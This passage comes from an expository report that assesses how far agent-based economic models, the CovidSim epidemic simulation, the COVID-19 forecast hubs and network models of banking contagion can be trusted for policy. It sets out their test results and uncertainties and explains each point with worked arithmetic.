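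The team also restricted how agents form expectations. Every agent forecasts output and inflation with an autoregression, a formula that predicts a variable from its own previous value, and updates the formula as new data arrive. For example, if the formula for next quarter's growth is 0.2% plus half of this quarter's growth, then growth of 1% leads to forecasts of 0.7%, then 0.55%, and eventually about 0.4%. The team's formula predicts the level of output instead of its growth rate, but works the same way. The agents don't understand their economy, but they use the best simple formula of this kind.

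To test the model, Poledna and colleagues started it from each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and late 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs into forecasts of up to 12 quarters. They forecast GDP, inflation, interest rates, household consumption, investment, government consumption and trade, and compared the errors with those of four other models. The simplest was an autoregression like the one the agents use. The second, a vector autoregression, predicts eight variables together, each from last quarter's values of all eight. The third, an error-correction model, also accounts for the fact that some variables, such as exports and GDP, drift apart only temporarily. The fourth was a DSGE model of Austria and the euro area.

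For GDP, the margins that Poledna and colleagues report work out to the following typical errors, in per cent:

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Simple autoregression | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| DSGE model | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Error-correction model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

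The agent-based model's error three years ahead is 49% lower than the vector autoregression's, but Poledna and colleagues themselves say that vector autoregressions with many parameters usually forecast badly. The simple autoregression, which takes a single line of arithmetic, did just as well as the agent-based model. The error-correction model forecast GDP better than the agent-based model at every horizon, but the agent-based model was better on inflation at every horizon and on government consumption after the first quarter. The DSGE model had the lowest errors on household consumption, but its errors on interest rates were two and a half to three times the autoregression's.

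Few of these differences are statistically significant. Even the 49% advantage has a p-value of 0.50, meaning that two equally accurate models would show a gap that large about half the time. The test covers barely ten years, or only three separate three-year periods, so the results cannot establish that the agent-based model is better than its rivals or that it is exactly as good. The researchers stress that they were only trying to build a simple prototype that performs comparably, not to show that it forecasts better.

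The model may nearly tie with the autoregression because all its agents expect what an autoregression predicts, and firms plan their production accordingly. If every firm expects 0.4% growth and makes 0.4% more, and nothing is in short supply, the economy grows by 0.4%. Poledna and colleagues describe such self-fulfilling growth paths and say that the model stays close to them. Much of its accuracy on GDP therefore probably comes from the agents' forecasting formula, and less from the millions of interactions between agents. If so, the forecasts are weak evidence that the model represents those interactions correctly, which it must do to be useful for judging a new policy.

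The interactions should matter more for individual industries, since the autoregression of GDP cannot forecast those at all. Compared with a vector autoregression of ten broad sectors, the agent-based model had mixed results. Its error was about 24% lower for construction one quarter ahead, but nearly four times as large for real estate three years ahead. Poledna and colleagues attribute such failures to factors outside the model, such as how statisticians estimate the rents that homeowners implicitly pay themselves.

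### Thirty-eight countries

Ten years in one country is a small sample, so Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) tested a larger one in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*. The team, which includes Farmer, extended Poledna's model with a housing market, more types of loan and more realistic households, and ran it for all 38 OECD members. To save computing time, they had each simulated agent represent 1,000 real ones.

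Wiese and colleagues also changed how firms plan. In Poledna's model, firms never aim to produce more than their present workers, materials and machines allow, which holds back growth. Wiese and colleagues instead estimated from data how much firms heed those limits. If a firm predicts demand D and its workforce can produce H, its target is D + χ(H − D), where χ lies between 0 and 1. A firm that expects to sell 120 units but has workers for 100 aims for 100 if χ is 1 and for 120 if χ is 0. The average estimate of χ for labour was 0.54 with one of the team's two calibration methods, which gives a target of about 109 in this example. The firm makes similar calculations for materials and machines and adopts the lowest target.

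Wiese and colleagues calibrated seven parameters, including χ, to data from 1990 to early 2013. They forecast GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment over three years from 20 starting points between 2013 and 2017. They report that their model had lower errors than Poledna's in 33 of the 38 countries and outperformed the simple autoregression by a highly significant margin.

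They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable each model made the data that later arrived and penalise extra parameters. About 65% of them favoured the new model, and roughly a third favoured the older one, which has no free parameters. The 760 comparisons are not independent, because successive three-year periods overlap and the countries trade with one another.

The result is stronger evidence than the Austrian test, since success in 33 countries is hard to attribute to luck. But the comparison covered two fairly modest rivals and included neither a DSGE model nor the error-correction model, which had beaten Poledna's model on Austrian GDP. The team also summarised errors by their median, so that unusual cases wouldn't distort the results. That is sensible for comparing typical accuracy, but it doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and those matter most to somebody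 worried about disasters. A year later, Farmer wrote that whether such models can outperform mainstream ones "remains an open question", and that his group was testing the Oxford model against stronger statistical rivals.

Wiese and colleagues also tested features from CANVAS, the Bank of Canada's extension of Poledna's model, that let each firm adjust its growth forecast to its own circumstances and its prices to its own costs and demand. They calibrated the model with each feature on and off, and it fit best with all of them off in all 38 countries. Real firms surely do look at their own costs, so these details probably just don't improve forecasts of national totals. They could still matter a great deal to a central bank trying to control inflation.

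Farmer mentions a plainer fault in a footnote. After publishing the Oxford model, the team realised that it mishandled government debt, so that nobody in the simulated economy pays for the government's borrowing. The model still outperformed its rivals, so good forecasts evidently did not reveal the error. Anyone using the model to study public borrowing would need to fix it first.

### Forecasts made after the event

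All of these tests took place after the events they "forecast". The usual safeguard is to give the model only data from before the forecast begins, but knowledge of later events can still affect the results in other ways.

Statistical offices revise their figures for years, and Austria's input–output tables appear four or five years late. Poledna and colleagues used the final versions, so a forecaster working in 2012 could not have run their model as they did. They acknowledge this, and the standard DSGE studies also use final data.

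Another is to supply the model with the future values of something it doesn't explain. In a separate exercise, Poledna and colleagues gave each model the actual path of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's typical error in forecasting GDP three years ahead fell from 3.0% to about 1.3%, and the autoregression's fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. Supplying these paths improved accuracy far more than choosing one model over the other. The agent-based model predicted a slowdown in early 2013 because the modellers had given it the coming fall in exports.

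Designers' knowledge of what actually happened is harder to remove from a model. Farmer and colleagues simulated the housing market of Washington, DC, from 1997 to 2010, which included the bubble before the 2008 crisis. They took unusual care to avoid overfitting, setting the parameters of each part separately from census records and house sales, without looking at the series they wanted to reproduce. Then they ran the whole model for 13 simulated years without intervening. The simulated bubble peaked somewhat early and too high, and the home-ownership rate was around 60%, compared with 65% to 70% in reality, but most of the nine series came reasonably close.

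Farmer calls the final value "in a sense" a 13-year forecast, while noting the strong influence of outside inputs. The modellers supplied the actual interest rates, migration and types of mortgage for each year, and they knew there had been a bubble when they decided what to include. Nobody in 1997 could have known that lending standards would loosen, and the team's main finding was that the simulated bubble almost vanished if lenders kept to their 1997 standards. The exercise is therefore much weaker evidence that the model could have predicted the bubble. It better supports the causal claim that loose lending mattered more than low interest rates, though even that depends on the simulated buyers and banks responding to easier credit as real ones did.

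Publishing a forecast before the outcome is known is a stricter test. On 8 May 2020, a team at Oxford that included Farmer predicted that the lockdown would cut British output by 21.5% in the second quarter of the year. The actual fall was 22.1%, and the predictions for individual industries were reasonably good too. The team had asked industry experts which supplies each industry could do without for two months, then modelled how shortages would spread day by day from suppliers to customers. Farmer concedes that this is barely an agent-based model, because nobody in it makes decisions. He thinks it worked because it copied the process by which output fell.

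That spring, Poledna and colleagues also published a projection that a lockdown lasting until mid-May would shrink the Austrian economy by slightly more than 6% in 2020. It shrank by 6.6%, but most sectors were not free of restrictions until the middle of 2021, so the projection's accuracy may be partly due to errors that cancelled out. The projection took its trade figures from another forecaster, and the team supported its estimate for 2021 by comparing it with other institutes' forecasts, which cannot show whether the estimate was accurate.

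### What central banks do with them

Some central banks have begun to use these models anyway. Farmer reports that the central banks of England, Italy, Hungary and Spain use agent-based models to analyse housing policy. The Bank of England worked with his group on a simpler model based on the Washington model and used it for advice on mortgage lending rules. The Bank of Canada uses a simulation of the whole economy, alongside conventional models, for advice on monetary policy. The four European banks are developing similar simulations.

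Farmer says less about finance ministries, but the Oxford team advised the British government during the pandemic. The team compared several scenarios and concluded that keeping industries such as manufacturing open while closing businesses that serve customers in person would do the least harm. The government adopted that policy, though Farmer doesn't claim that it did so because of the model.

These uses are some evidence that officials find the models helpful, but not that the models are accurate. Housing suits the method because a typical limit on mortgages affects young buyers, landlords and existing owners differently, and a model with one average household cannot show who loses. Standard models also have trouble representing how houses sell. Sellers set a price and cut it every month or so until somebody buys, and during the boom there could be ten times as many buyers as sellers.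 A central bank can learn from an agent-based model which groups a rule would affect without trusting it to predict next year's prices. The Bank of Canada also runs the simulation beside other models, which limits the damage if it is wrong.

### Why it worked where it did

The Austrian and OECD models started from data that governments took a long time to assemble. Austrian officials count the firms in every industry, and their accounts record what each industry buys from the others, what people earn and what they pay in tax. These numbers are linked because one agent's spending is another's income. An error in spending will therefore usually make something else fail to add up, although the Oxford team's trouble with government debt shows that this check can miss errors.

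Short horizons also help. The mix of industries, the tax system and the habits of firms change little over three years, so a model can get most of its forecast right by copying today's structure. Poledna and colleagues leave out productivity growth and demographic change, which they would need to add for long-run simulations. Forecasters can also check their predictions against new figures each quarter, and they have decades of past figures from which to estimate the formulas that both the statistical models and the simulated agents use.

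Someone simulating the spread of AI through an economy over 20 years would have few of these advantages, because the main question would be how the economy's structure changes. Even in Austria, a fairly small break in the records restricted the test. European statisticians changed the industry definitions in the input–output tables between 2009 and 2010, so Poledna and colleagues began their tests in 2010 and could not start the model before the financial crisis.

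## What did COVID-19 show about simulations used for policy?

The teams that simulated Austria and the OECD countries could check their results against years of official figures. Epidemiologists advising governments in early 2020 had only a few weeks of data from abroad on a new virus, and no record of how people behave during a long national lockdown. The best-known simulation that spring was CovidSim, which researchers at Imperial College London adapted from a model for planning against pandemic influenza. It is an individual-based model, epidemiologists' term for an agent-based model whose agents are people who can catch a disease.

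### How CovidSim works

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which became known as Report 9, describes the model and its results. The model uses detailed population density data to place simulated people across Great Britain, and census data to set their ages and household sizes. It adds schools and workplaces of realistic sizes and uses commuting distances to assign people to workplaces. In the model, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and the rest through chance encounters in the community.

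The team also assumed that symptoms appear about five days after infection and that the reproduction number R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions, is 2.4. They took this R0 value from the early outbreak in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. In the simulation, about 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, 30% of those need intensive care, and half of the patients in intensive care die. Overall, 0.9% of infected people die. The team adjusted the number of early infections until the simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March 2020.

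Some of the model's inputs were based on influenza. Ferguson and colleagues gave simulated pupils twice as many contacts at school as people have elsewhere, to reproduce how often children caught flu in past pandemics. They also assumed that children pass on the coronavirus as much as adults do, and said that their results on closing schools depended on this assumption.

The model represents each restriction as a change in contacts. When someone falls ill under household quarantine, the whole family is supposed to stay at home for 14 days. In the half of households that comply, contacts in the community fall by 75% but contacts within the household double. Social distancing of the whole population cuts contacts in the community by 75% and at work by 25%, and raises contacts at home by 25%. Ferguson and colleagues called their assumptions plausible and largely pessimistic, and reported that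 the model reproduced effects seen in earlier studies. But they pointed out that no government had ever tried such disruptive measures for so long.

### What the team projected

With no restrictions and no change in behaviour, 81% of the simulated population caught the virus. The simulation produced about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and demand for intensive-care beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

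These headline figures depend little on the simulated schools and commuters. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so if 81% are infected and 0.9% of those die, there are about 470,000 deaths. The 81% is itself fairly close to the result of a textbook formula. If people mix at random, the share z who are eventually infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), which gives 88% when R0 is 2.4.

The same arithmetic shows that the estimate was less certain than it looked. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*, a study of deaths in different age groups, quotes Report 9's range as 410,000 to 550,000 deaths. That range comes only from varying R0. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that between 0.4% and 1.4% of infected people die, and that uncertainty alone would put the toll between about 210,000 and 740,000.

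The simulated geography and households mattered more when Ferguson and colleagues compared restrictions. They considered mitigation, which slows the epidemic without stopping it, and suppression, which pushes the number of people each case infects below one so that cases fall. The most effective mitigation policy combined three months of isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their households with a slightly longer period of distancing for people over 70. In the simulation, it halved deaths to about 250,000, but peak demand for intensive care was still eight times capacity.

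To model suppression, the team added distancing for everybody and closed schools and most universities. Both measures started when weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold and stopped when cases fell to a quarter of it. With R0 at 2.4, the model produced between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on the threshold, and distancing was in force more than 70% of the time. Infections rose again when the measures ended. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

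### How the results reached the government

On 16 March 2020, the day Imperial published the paper, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered slides with extracts from it. The government later released the slides as *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID19) intervention strategies, 16 March 2020* (2020), with a note that they should not be read without the full paper and that the work had not been peer reviewed. On 17 March, Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) reported that the paper had prompted a quick change of strategy in the US and UK. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of the models' assumptions, also says that the Imperial team's work informed much of Britain's policy.

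It is harder to tell how much of the change was due to the simulation. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had rejected mitigation for Britain only in the previous few days, for two reasons that did not come from the simulation. Experience in Italy and Britain had doubled their estimate of how many patients would need intensive care, and the National Health Service had become more certain about how many it could treat. But even with the earlier estimate, demand would have been four times capacity instead of eight, so the earlier planning figures should already have looked alarming. Some of the influence that people later credited to the model probably came from the hospital data.

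The figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario projection. Ferguson and colleagues called its assumptions unlikely and thought people would probably change their behaviour even without orders. Yet they also wrote that they "would predict" this number, which made it easy to mistake for a forecast. The same problem arose with a paper from two weeks earlier, Imperial College London's *NPIs summary* (2020). Its published version has an added note that the results describe a reasonable worst case and should not be taken as a forecast of the most likely outcome.

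Britain imposed restrictions, so its actual death toll cannot be used to check the projection of 510,000 deaths. The projections for suppression are easier to check because they are for policies closer to the one Britain adopted.

### Varying the inputs

Researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland checked how much the uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affected its results. The first author was Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, which published a summary of the study (CWI, 2021).

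CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which play no part in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial modellers, Edeling's team picked out 60 that might matter and gave each a plausible range, treating every value within it as equally likely. Trying every combination of three values for each input would take more than 10^28 runs. They therefore used a method that starts with one value for each input and adds more only for the inputs that change the results most, which left 19 inputs. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression policies.

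The stricter scenario assumed an R0 of 2.4, with distancing and school closures starting at 60 new intensive-care cases a week and ending at 15. Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for this scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high, and a few results were five or six times as high. The looser scenario assumed an R0 of 2.6, with restrictions starting at 400 cases a week and ending at 300. Its simulated death toll reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the standard inputs, but could get there in fewer than 200 days with other reasonable inputs.

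Edeling's team measured how much the model magnified uncertainty by comparing the spread of the inputs with the spread of the results, each as a share of its average. The standard deviation of an input was 19.5% of its average. For deaths, it was 61% under the stricter policy, about three times as large, and 39% under the looser one, about twice as large. The "300%" in accounts of the study refers to the threefold figure.

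The team also calculated Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths under the stricter policy and two-thirds under the looser one: the latency period (the time before an infected person becomes infectious), the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts. The latency period mattered mainly early in the epidemic. After that, most of the uncertainty came from how people would behave under the restrictions, and much less came from the simulated places and distances.

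### Why uncertain inputs were not the whole problem

Recorded deaths in Britain did not match the range of simulated results well under either policy, although the looser policy came closer. The simulated epidemic also took off too slowly, which suggests that the virus had been spreading in Britain earlier than Report 9 assumed. If uncertain inputs were the only problem and their ranges were wide enough, the real figures should usually fall within the range of results, so something else must have been wrong.

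Edeling's team pointed to two other kinds of uncertainty, about the scenario and about the model's structure. The scenario is the set of conditions modellers specify, such as R0, the start of the epidemic and the rule for imposing restrictions. The government never followed the modelled rule of locking down at 60 cases and reopening at 15. The team tried to estimate more realistic thresholds from the data, but that did not solve the problem. Structural uncertainty arises when, for example, the program leaves out a process that affects how the virus spreads. Changing the existing inputs won't show how much the omission matters.

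The modellers could have adjusted the scenario until the simulated deaths matched the real ones, but that would have been calibration and wouldn't have shown that the model was right. Edeling's team noted that Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed their settings would reproduce deaths over the following months. Their main conclusions were that governments would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

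Another kind of check is whether the program gives the same results when it is rerun. Edeling's team reproduced Report 9's results exactly with the original code, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and could not do so on a Linux computer. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later published the files needed to regenerate the main British tables, which received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme for independently rerunning research code. Such checks help find errors in a program, but they are not evidence that people behave as the program assumes.

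### Leaving lockdown in the Netherlands

Edeling and his co-author Daan Crommelin also took part in a study that found a similar dependence on behaviour in a much simpler model. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, simulated one million people in conditions based on the Netherlands after its first lockdown. They compared four ways of reopening:

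- Flattening the curve allows activities to resume while keeping some restrictions on everybody.
- Contact tracing finds and isolates infected people and those they have met.
- Intermittent lockdown alternates closure, for 40 days on average, with about 15 days of normal life.
- Phased opening lifts restrictions one region at a time.

The team called a strategy robust if it had at least a 95% chance of keeping the peak number of intensive-care patients within capacity, which was 109 beds per million people. None of the four strategies met this standard. Contact tracing came closest, with about a 50% chance.

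For the three strategies that relied on general restrictions, the share of people who followed the rules accounted for at least 30% of the variation in peak demand, and for about 70% under intermittent lockdown. Under the strategy of flattening the curve, the simulated hospitals generally ran out of beds if fewer than about 85% of people complied. With contact tracing, the time it took to identify an infected person mattered most. Uncertainty about the virus mattered less.

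In both models, much of the uncertainty was about how people would respond to rules they had never lived under. A simulation of a society's response to a new AI policy would have the same problem. And epidemiologists can at least compare their projections with new cases and deaths every week.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, and weak evidence about what restrictions achieve. They wanted modellers to report a range of possible outcomes and keep checking their models against what happened.

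The best evidence on their main charge comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in April 2020. Every week, teams submitted forecasts in a common format before the outcome was known. The hub compared them with a naive baseline that, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, uses the latest observed figure as its forecast and past weekly changes to set a range around it.

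*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to December 2021. Its score rewards forecasts that are both precise and close to the outcome. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. The abstract says that most case forecasts beat the baseline, which seems inconsistent with these counts.

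The teams were also too confident. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Only one team's ranges did so at least 90% of the time at all three levels (county, state and national), and another team's did so only 23% of the time at one level. Forecasts were less accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead, and least accurate when cases were changing quickly, which is when officials most need them. In September 2021 the hub stopped including case forecasts more than one week ahead in its main combined forecast, and that December the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts altogether.

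Deaths were easier to forecast, probably because they come weeks after infection, so many of the people who will die in the next few weeks already have the virus. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models over 79 weeks. Accuracy varied widely between models, but an ensemble that combined forecasts was reliable and did better than every contributing model. The forecasts still reached only a few weeks ahead. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a similar project whose researchers considered forecasts three and four weeks ahead to be of limited use.

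The hub accepted models of every kind, including purely statistical ones, so these scores don't test individual-based models specifically. But even short-range forecasts of a heavily monitored epidemic were often no more accurate than repeating last week's number.

### Longer projections and combined models

To look further ahead, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the coming months under agreed assumptions, such as how many people would be vaccinated. The organisers later compared nearly 1.8 million of these projections with what happened. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks, until unanticipated new variants made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, an ensemble of the models was consistently more reliable than any single one.

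Ensembles do well partly because errors cancel out. If one model predicts 80 deaths, another predicts 130 and 100 people die, the models are wrong by 20 and 30, but their average of 105 is wrong by only five. Averaging doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. In the early Omicron wave of December 2021, cases in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% range at every horizon, including one week ahead. The models may have shared mistakes about behaviour too. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

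### Forecasts that change the outcome

Defenders of the modellers also reply that a forecast can prevent the disaster it predicts by leading people to be more careful or a government to act. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback among the difficulties of forecasting an epidemic.

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for their reaction. Suppose hospitals will admit 1,000 patients next month if nobody reacts, but people prevent one admission for every two that are forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would be wrong, because hospitals would then admit only 500 patients. But if the forecaster publishes 667, people will prevent about 333 admissions and the forecast will be right.

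Sometimes no published forecast can come true, because the government's response to it changes the outcome. Suppose there will be 1,000 hospital admissions without a lockdown and 300 with one, and the government locks down only if the forecast exceeds 800. Any forecast above 800 leads to 300 admissions, and any other forecast leads to 1,000, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster could still give the government two correct projections, one with a lockdown and one without.

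This defence works well for the figure of 510,000 deaths, since Britain did impose restrictions, but it doesn't excuse every error. In January 2021 the American forecasts missed a large fall in cases, which frightened people might have helped to cause. In December 2021 they missed a large rise, which public alarm doesn't explain well. The defence also doesn't help with the test by Edeling's team, because the projections it compared with recorded deaths already included strong restrictions.

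### Can a wrong model still rank policies correctly?

Someone choosing between two policies may need to know only which would lead to fewer deaths, not how many people would die under each. An error that affects both policies equally won't change their ranking. Ferguson and colleagues reported, for example, that the relative effectiveness of different policies did not change for R0 values between 2.0 and 2.6.

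Their own results support this only in part. They compared the best mitigation policy with the same policy plus the closure of schools and universities. When three-month measures began after 100 intensive-care cases, the simulated policies achieved these reductions compared with doing nothing:

| | Peak beds, R0 = 2.2 | Peak beds, R0 = 2.4 | Deaths, R0 = 2.2 | Deaths, R0 = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
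| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for over-70s | 69% | 67% | 49% | 49% |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 48% | 69% | 19% | 29% |

Closing schools slightly reduces peak demand for beds if R0 is 2.4 but makes the peak much worse if R0 is 2.2. In March 2020 nobody could reliably tell these two values apart.

Surprisingly, adding school closures increased deaths at both values, from about 260,000 to about 360,000 when R0 was 2.4. Closing schools prevented more infections during the three months, so more people could still catch the virus when all the measures ended, and the second wave was larger. In the suppression policies, where the government could bring restrictions back, adding school closures reduced deaths for every value of R0 and every threshold the team tried. Whether closing schools saved lives in the simulation therefore depended on what the government would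 do months later.

Larger differences between policies were more dependable. If deaths under the stricter suppression policy that Edeling's team tested were six times Report 9's figure, they would total about 52,000, far below the 250,000 under the best mitigation policy. The comparison is rough because Edeling's team didn't vary the inputs for mitigation, and an error in the model's structure could affect both figures. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make it fairly convincing that suppression would prevent more deaths than mitigation.

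How policies rank can also depend on which outcome officials most want to avoid. In the Dutch model, contact tracing had the best chance of keeping intensive care within capacity, but it was more likely than flattening the curve or phased opening to produce a very high peak of more than 400 patients per million people. Gugole and colleagues warned against treating their results as a definitive ranking, because different assumptions about the inputs could change the order.

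Such rankings are also hard to check against events, because a country follows only one policy at a time. Ferguson and colleagues noted that many governments had introduced several measures together, which made it hard to separate their effects.

Rankings by deaths also leave out the burden of the restrictions. Ferguson and colleagues recorded how long distancing would last under each suppression policy. With the lowest threshold and R0 at 2.0, a package with household quarantine but open schools required distancing 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a package that closed schools instead. With R0 at 2.6, the order reversed, to 68% and 94%. Ferguson and colleagues did not estimate the economic effects of either package.

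## How far can network models of cascading failure be trusted?

When a firm, bank or computer system fails, it can bring down others that depend on it, much as an infected person infects contacts. The reproduction number that epidemiologists use for a virus also applies to these failures, and network models calculate how far they would spread. Economists had been applying these models to banks for about a decade before the 2008 financial crisis, so there is a record to judge them by.

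### From links to a cascade

A network model of failure needs a list of links and a transmission rule, which determines when a failure passes along a link. Suppose each of 10,000 firms has ten others depending on it, and each dependent has a 9% chance of failing if the firm it depends on fails. R, the average number of further failures that one failure causes, is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. The first failure causes 0.9 others on average, those cause 0.81, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1−R), which is 10 failures at R = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. These totals assume a network so large that no failure reaches a firm that has already failed.

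When R is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until too few firms remain to sustain it. In a random network, every firm is equally likely to depend on any other. A given firm escapes each failure with probability 1 − R/N, where N is the number of firms. If a share s of the firms eventually fail, the firm survives all sN failures with probability (1 − R/N)^(sN), or about e^(−Rs). Since the survivors make up 1 − s of all firms, s = 1 − e^(−Rs). This is the textbook epidemic formula that came close to CovidSim's figure for infections. At R = 1.1 it gives about 18%. The same reasoning, applied to the failures that one firm causes, shows that a single failure also has about an 18% chance of starting a cascade this large.

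If the chance of transmission is 9%, one failure leads to about ten in all. If it is 11%, one failure may bring down about 1,760 firms. An error of two percentage points is easy to make. Even if each link transmits failure independently of the others, a researcher would have to observe about 3,500 links to failed firms to estimate the chance of transmission to within one percentage point.

A history without large cascades doesn't show that R is below 1 either. At R = 1.1, 82% of failures die out after bringing down about 11 firms on average, and these look almost exactly like failures at R = 0.9. Even if ten firms failed on separate occasions, there would be a 14% chance that none of them set off a large cascade. Small errors in R matter much less far from the threshold. Raising R from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the total number of failures from 1.4 to 2, and raising it from 3.0 to 3.2 raises the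 share of firms affected from 94% to 95%. The model's predictions are least reliable near R = 1, where they matter most, as in Granovetter's riot.

Gai and Kapadia's *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008) reached a similar conclusion about banks six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It described financial systems as "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion may be very unlikely but extremely widespread if it happens. It added that a system's past resilience to large shocks is not a reliable guide to the future.

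### How one bank can topple another

For banks, modellers can take much of the transmission rule from balance sheets. Glasserman and Young's (2016) survey, also called *Contagion in Financial Networks*, gives an example with three institutions. A mortgage company, A, has loans worth 100 and owes 95 to bank B, so its net worth is 5. Bank B owes 60 to depositors and 30 to bank C, and its net worth is also 5. Bank C's net worth is 1.

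Suppose A's borrowers fail to repay 25. A can pay B only 75, so B loses 20, which is four times its net worth. B splits the 75 among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them, so C gets 25 instead of 30 and fails too. But if A had lost only 7, B would have lost 2 and survived. B fails only if A loses more than 10, and C only if A loses more than 13.

Each bank's net worth absorbs some of the loss, so a loss that makes one bank fail is usually too small to make the next one fail. Under Glasserman and Young's assumptions about the distribution of losses, if bank A has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that its losses also make bank B fail is less than one in 10,000.

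Most simulations of real banking systems start by assuming that one bank fails and that its lenders lose a fixed share of what they lent it. Any lender whose loss exceeds its net worth fails too, and the researcher repeats the calculation until no more banks fail.

### What the simulations found before and after 2008

In August 2007 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a review of these simulations, *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*. It concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could not be fully ruled out, at least in some countries, and that they could destroy a large part of the banking system if they happened.

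*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) covers more than 15 studies. In the worst simulated cases, banks holding about 15% to 20% of total assets failed in Belgium, Italy, Britain and Germany, while studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little danger. The results depended heavily on the assumptions. In the German study, the worst case was 76% of assets when the model used the full amount each bank had lent to every other bank, and less than 10% when it first offset the debts that two banks owed each other. State guarantees also reduced the worst case to 15%.

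The share of a loan that lenders lose when a borrower fails is another uncertain input. When the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, people expected much larger losses than its creditors ended up with, having recovered 72% of their money after 25 years. Small changes in this input can greatly affect a model's results. Researchers studying Austria found that bankruptcy costs made little difference until they passed 10%, after which contagion became much more frequent and severe.

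Upper writes that the models "clearly did not predict the crisis" and that he knew of no significant policy decision during it that they had influenced. He thinks a state-of-the-art simulation would probably not have predicted the shock waves from Lehman's bankruptcy. The simulations covered losses on loans between banks, and no major institution failed because of its direct losses on Lehman. This fits the simulated result that such failures are rare, but it is weak confirmation because governments rescued almost every other important institution that was about to fail.

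The trouble mostly spread in other ways. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that invested savers' cash in short-term debt, held Lehman debt and had to close. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds, including some that held no Lehman debt, and banks and companies lost a major source of short-term loans. The insurer AIG came closer to the picture of falling dominoes. It had guaranteed pools of assets that included risky mortgages. As these assets lost value, the banks that had bought the guarantees demanded collateral that AIG could not provide, and the American government rescued it. Yet in many cases the losses were not large enough to require AIG to pay out on the guarantee itself.

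Upper identifies two main weaknesses in the simulations. Most of them began with the unexpected failure of a single bank, whereas most banking crises start with a shock that hits several banks at once. The simulated banks also did not react as their neighbours got into trouble, while real banks cut credit lines and refuse to renew loans, which can cause a struggling bank to fail.

A Swiss simulation shows how much the transmission rule matters. When all banks called in their loans to one another at once, banks with almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, while banks with just under 5% became insolvent, meaning they owed more than they owned. A model that counted only insolvencies would have missed nearly all of the damage.

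Later work helps explain why direct losses spread so little. Glasserman and Young estimated that none of 90 large European banks owed more than 43% of its debts to other financial institutions. Each euro that a failed bank doesn't repay therefore costs other institutions at most 43 cents, which can cost the next ones at most 18 cents, and so on. The total, including the first euro, is at most 1/(1−0.43), or about 1.76 euros with their unrounded figure. This is the same series as 1/(1−R), with R at most 0.43.

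The estimate doesn't require a map of who owes what to whom, which makes it more trustworthy than most simulations. But it gives an upper limit only for losses from unpaid debts. Young and Glasserman (2014) stress in *How likely is contagion in financial networks* that bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence can magnify a shock beyond these losses.

### Filling in the missing links

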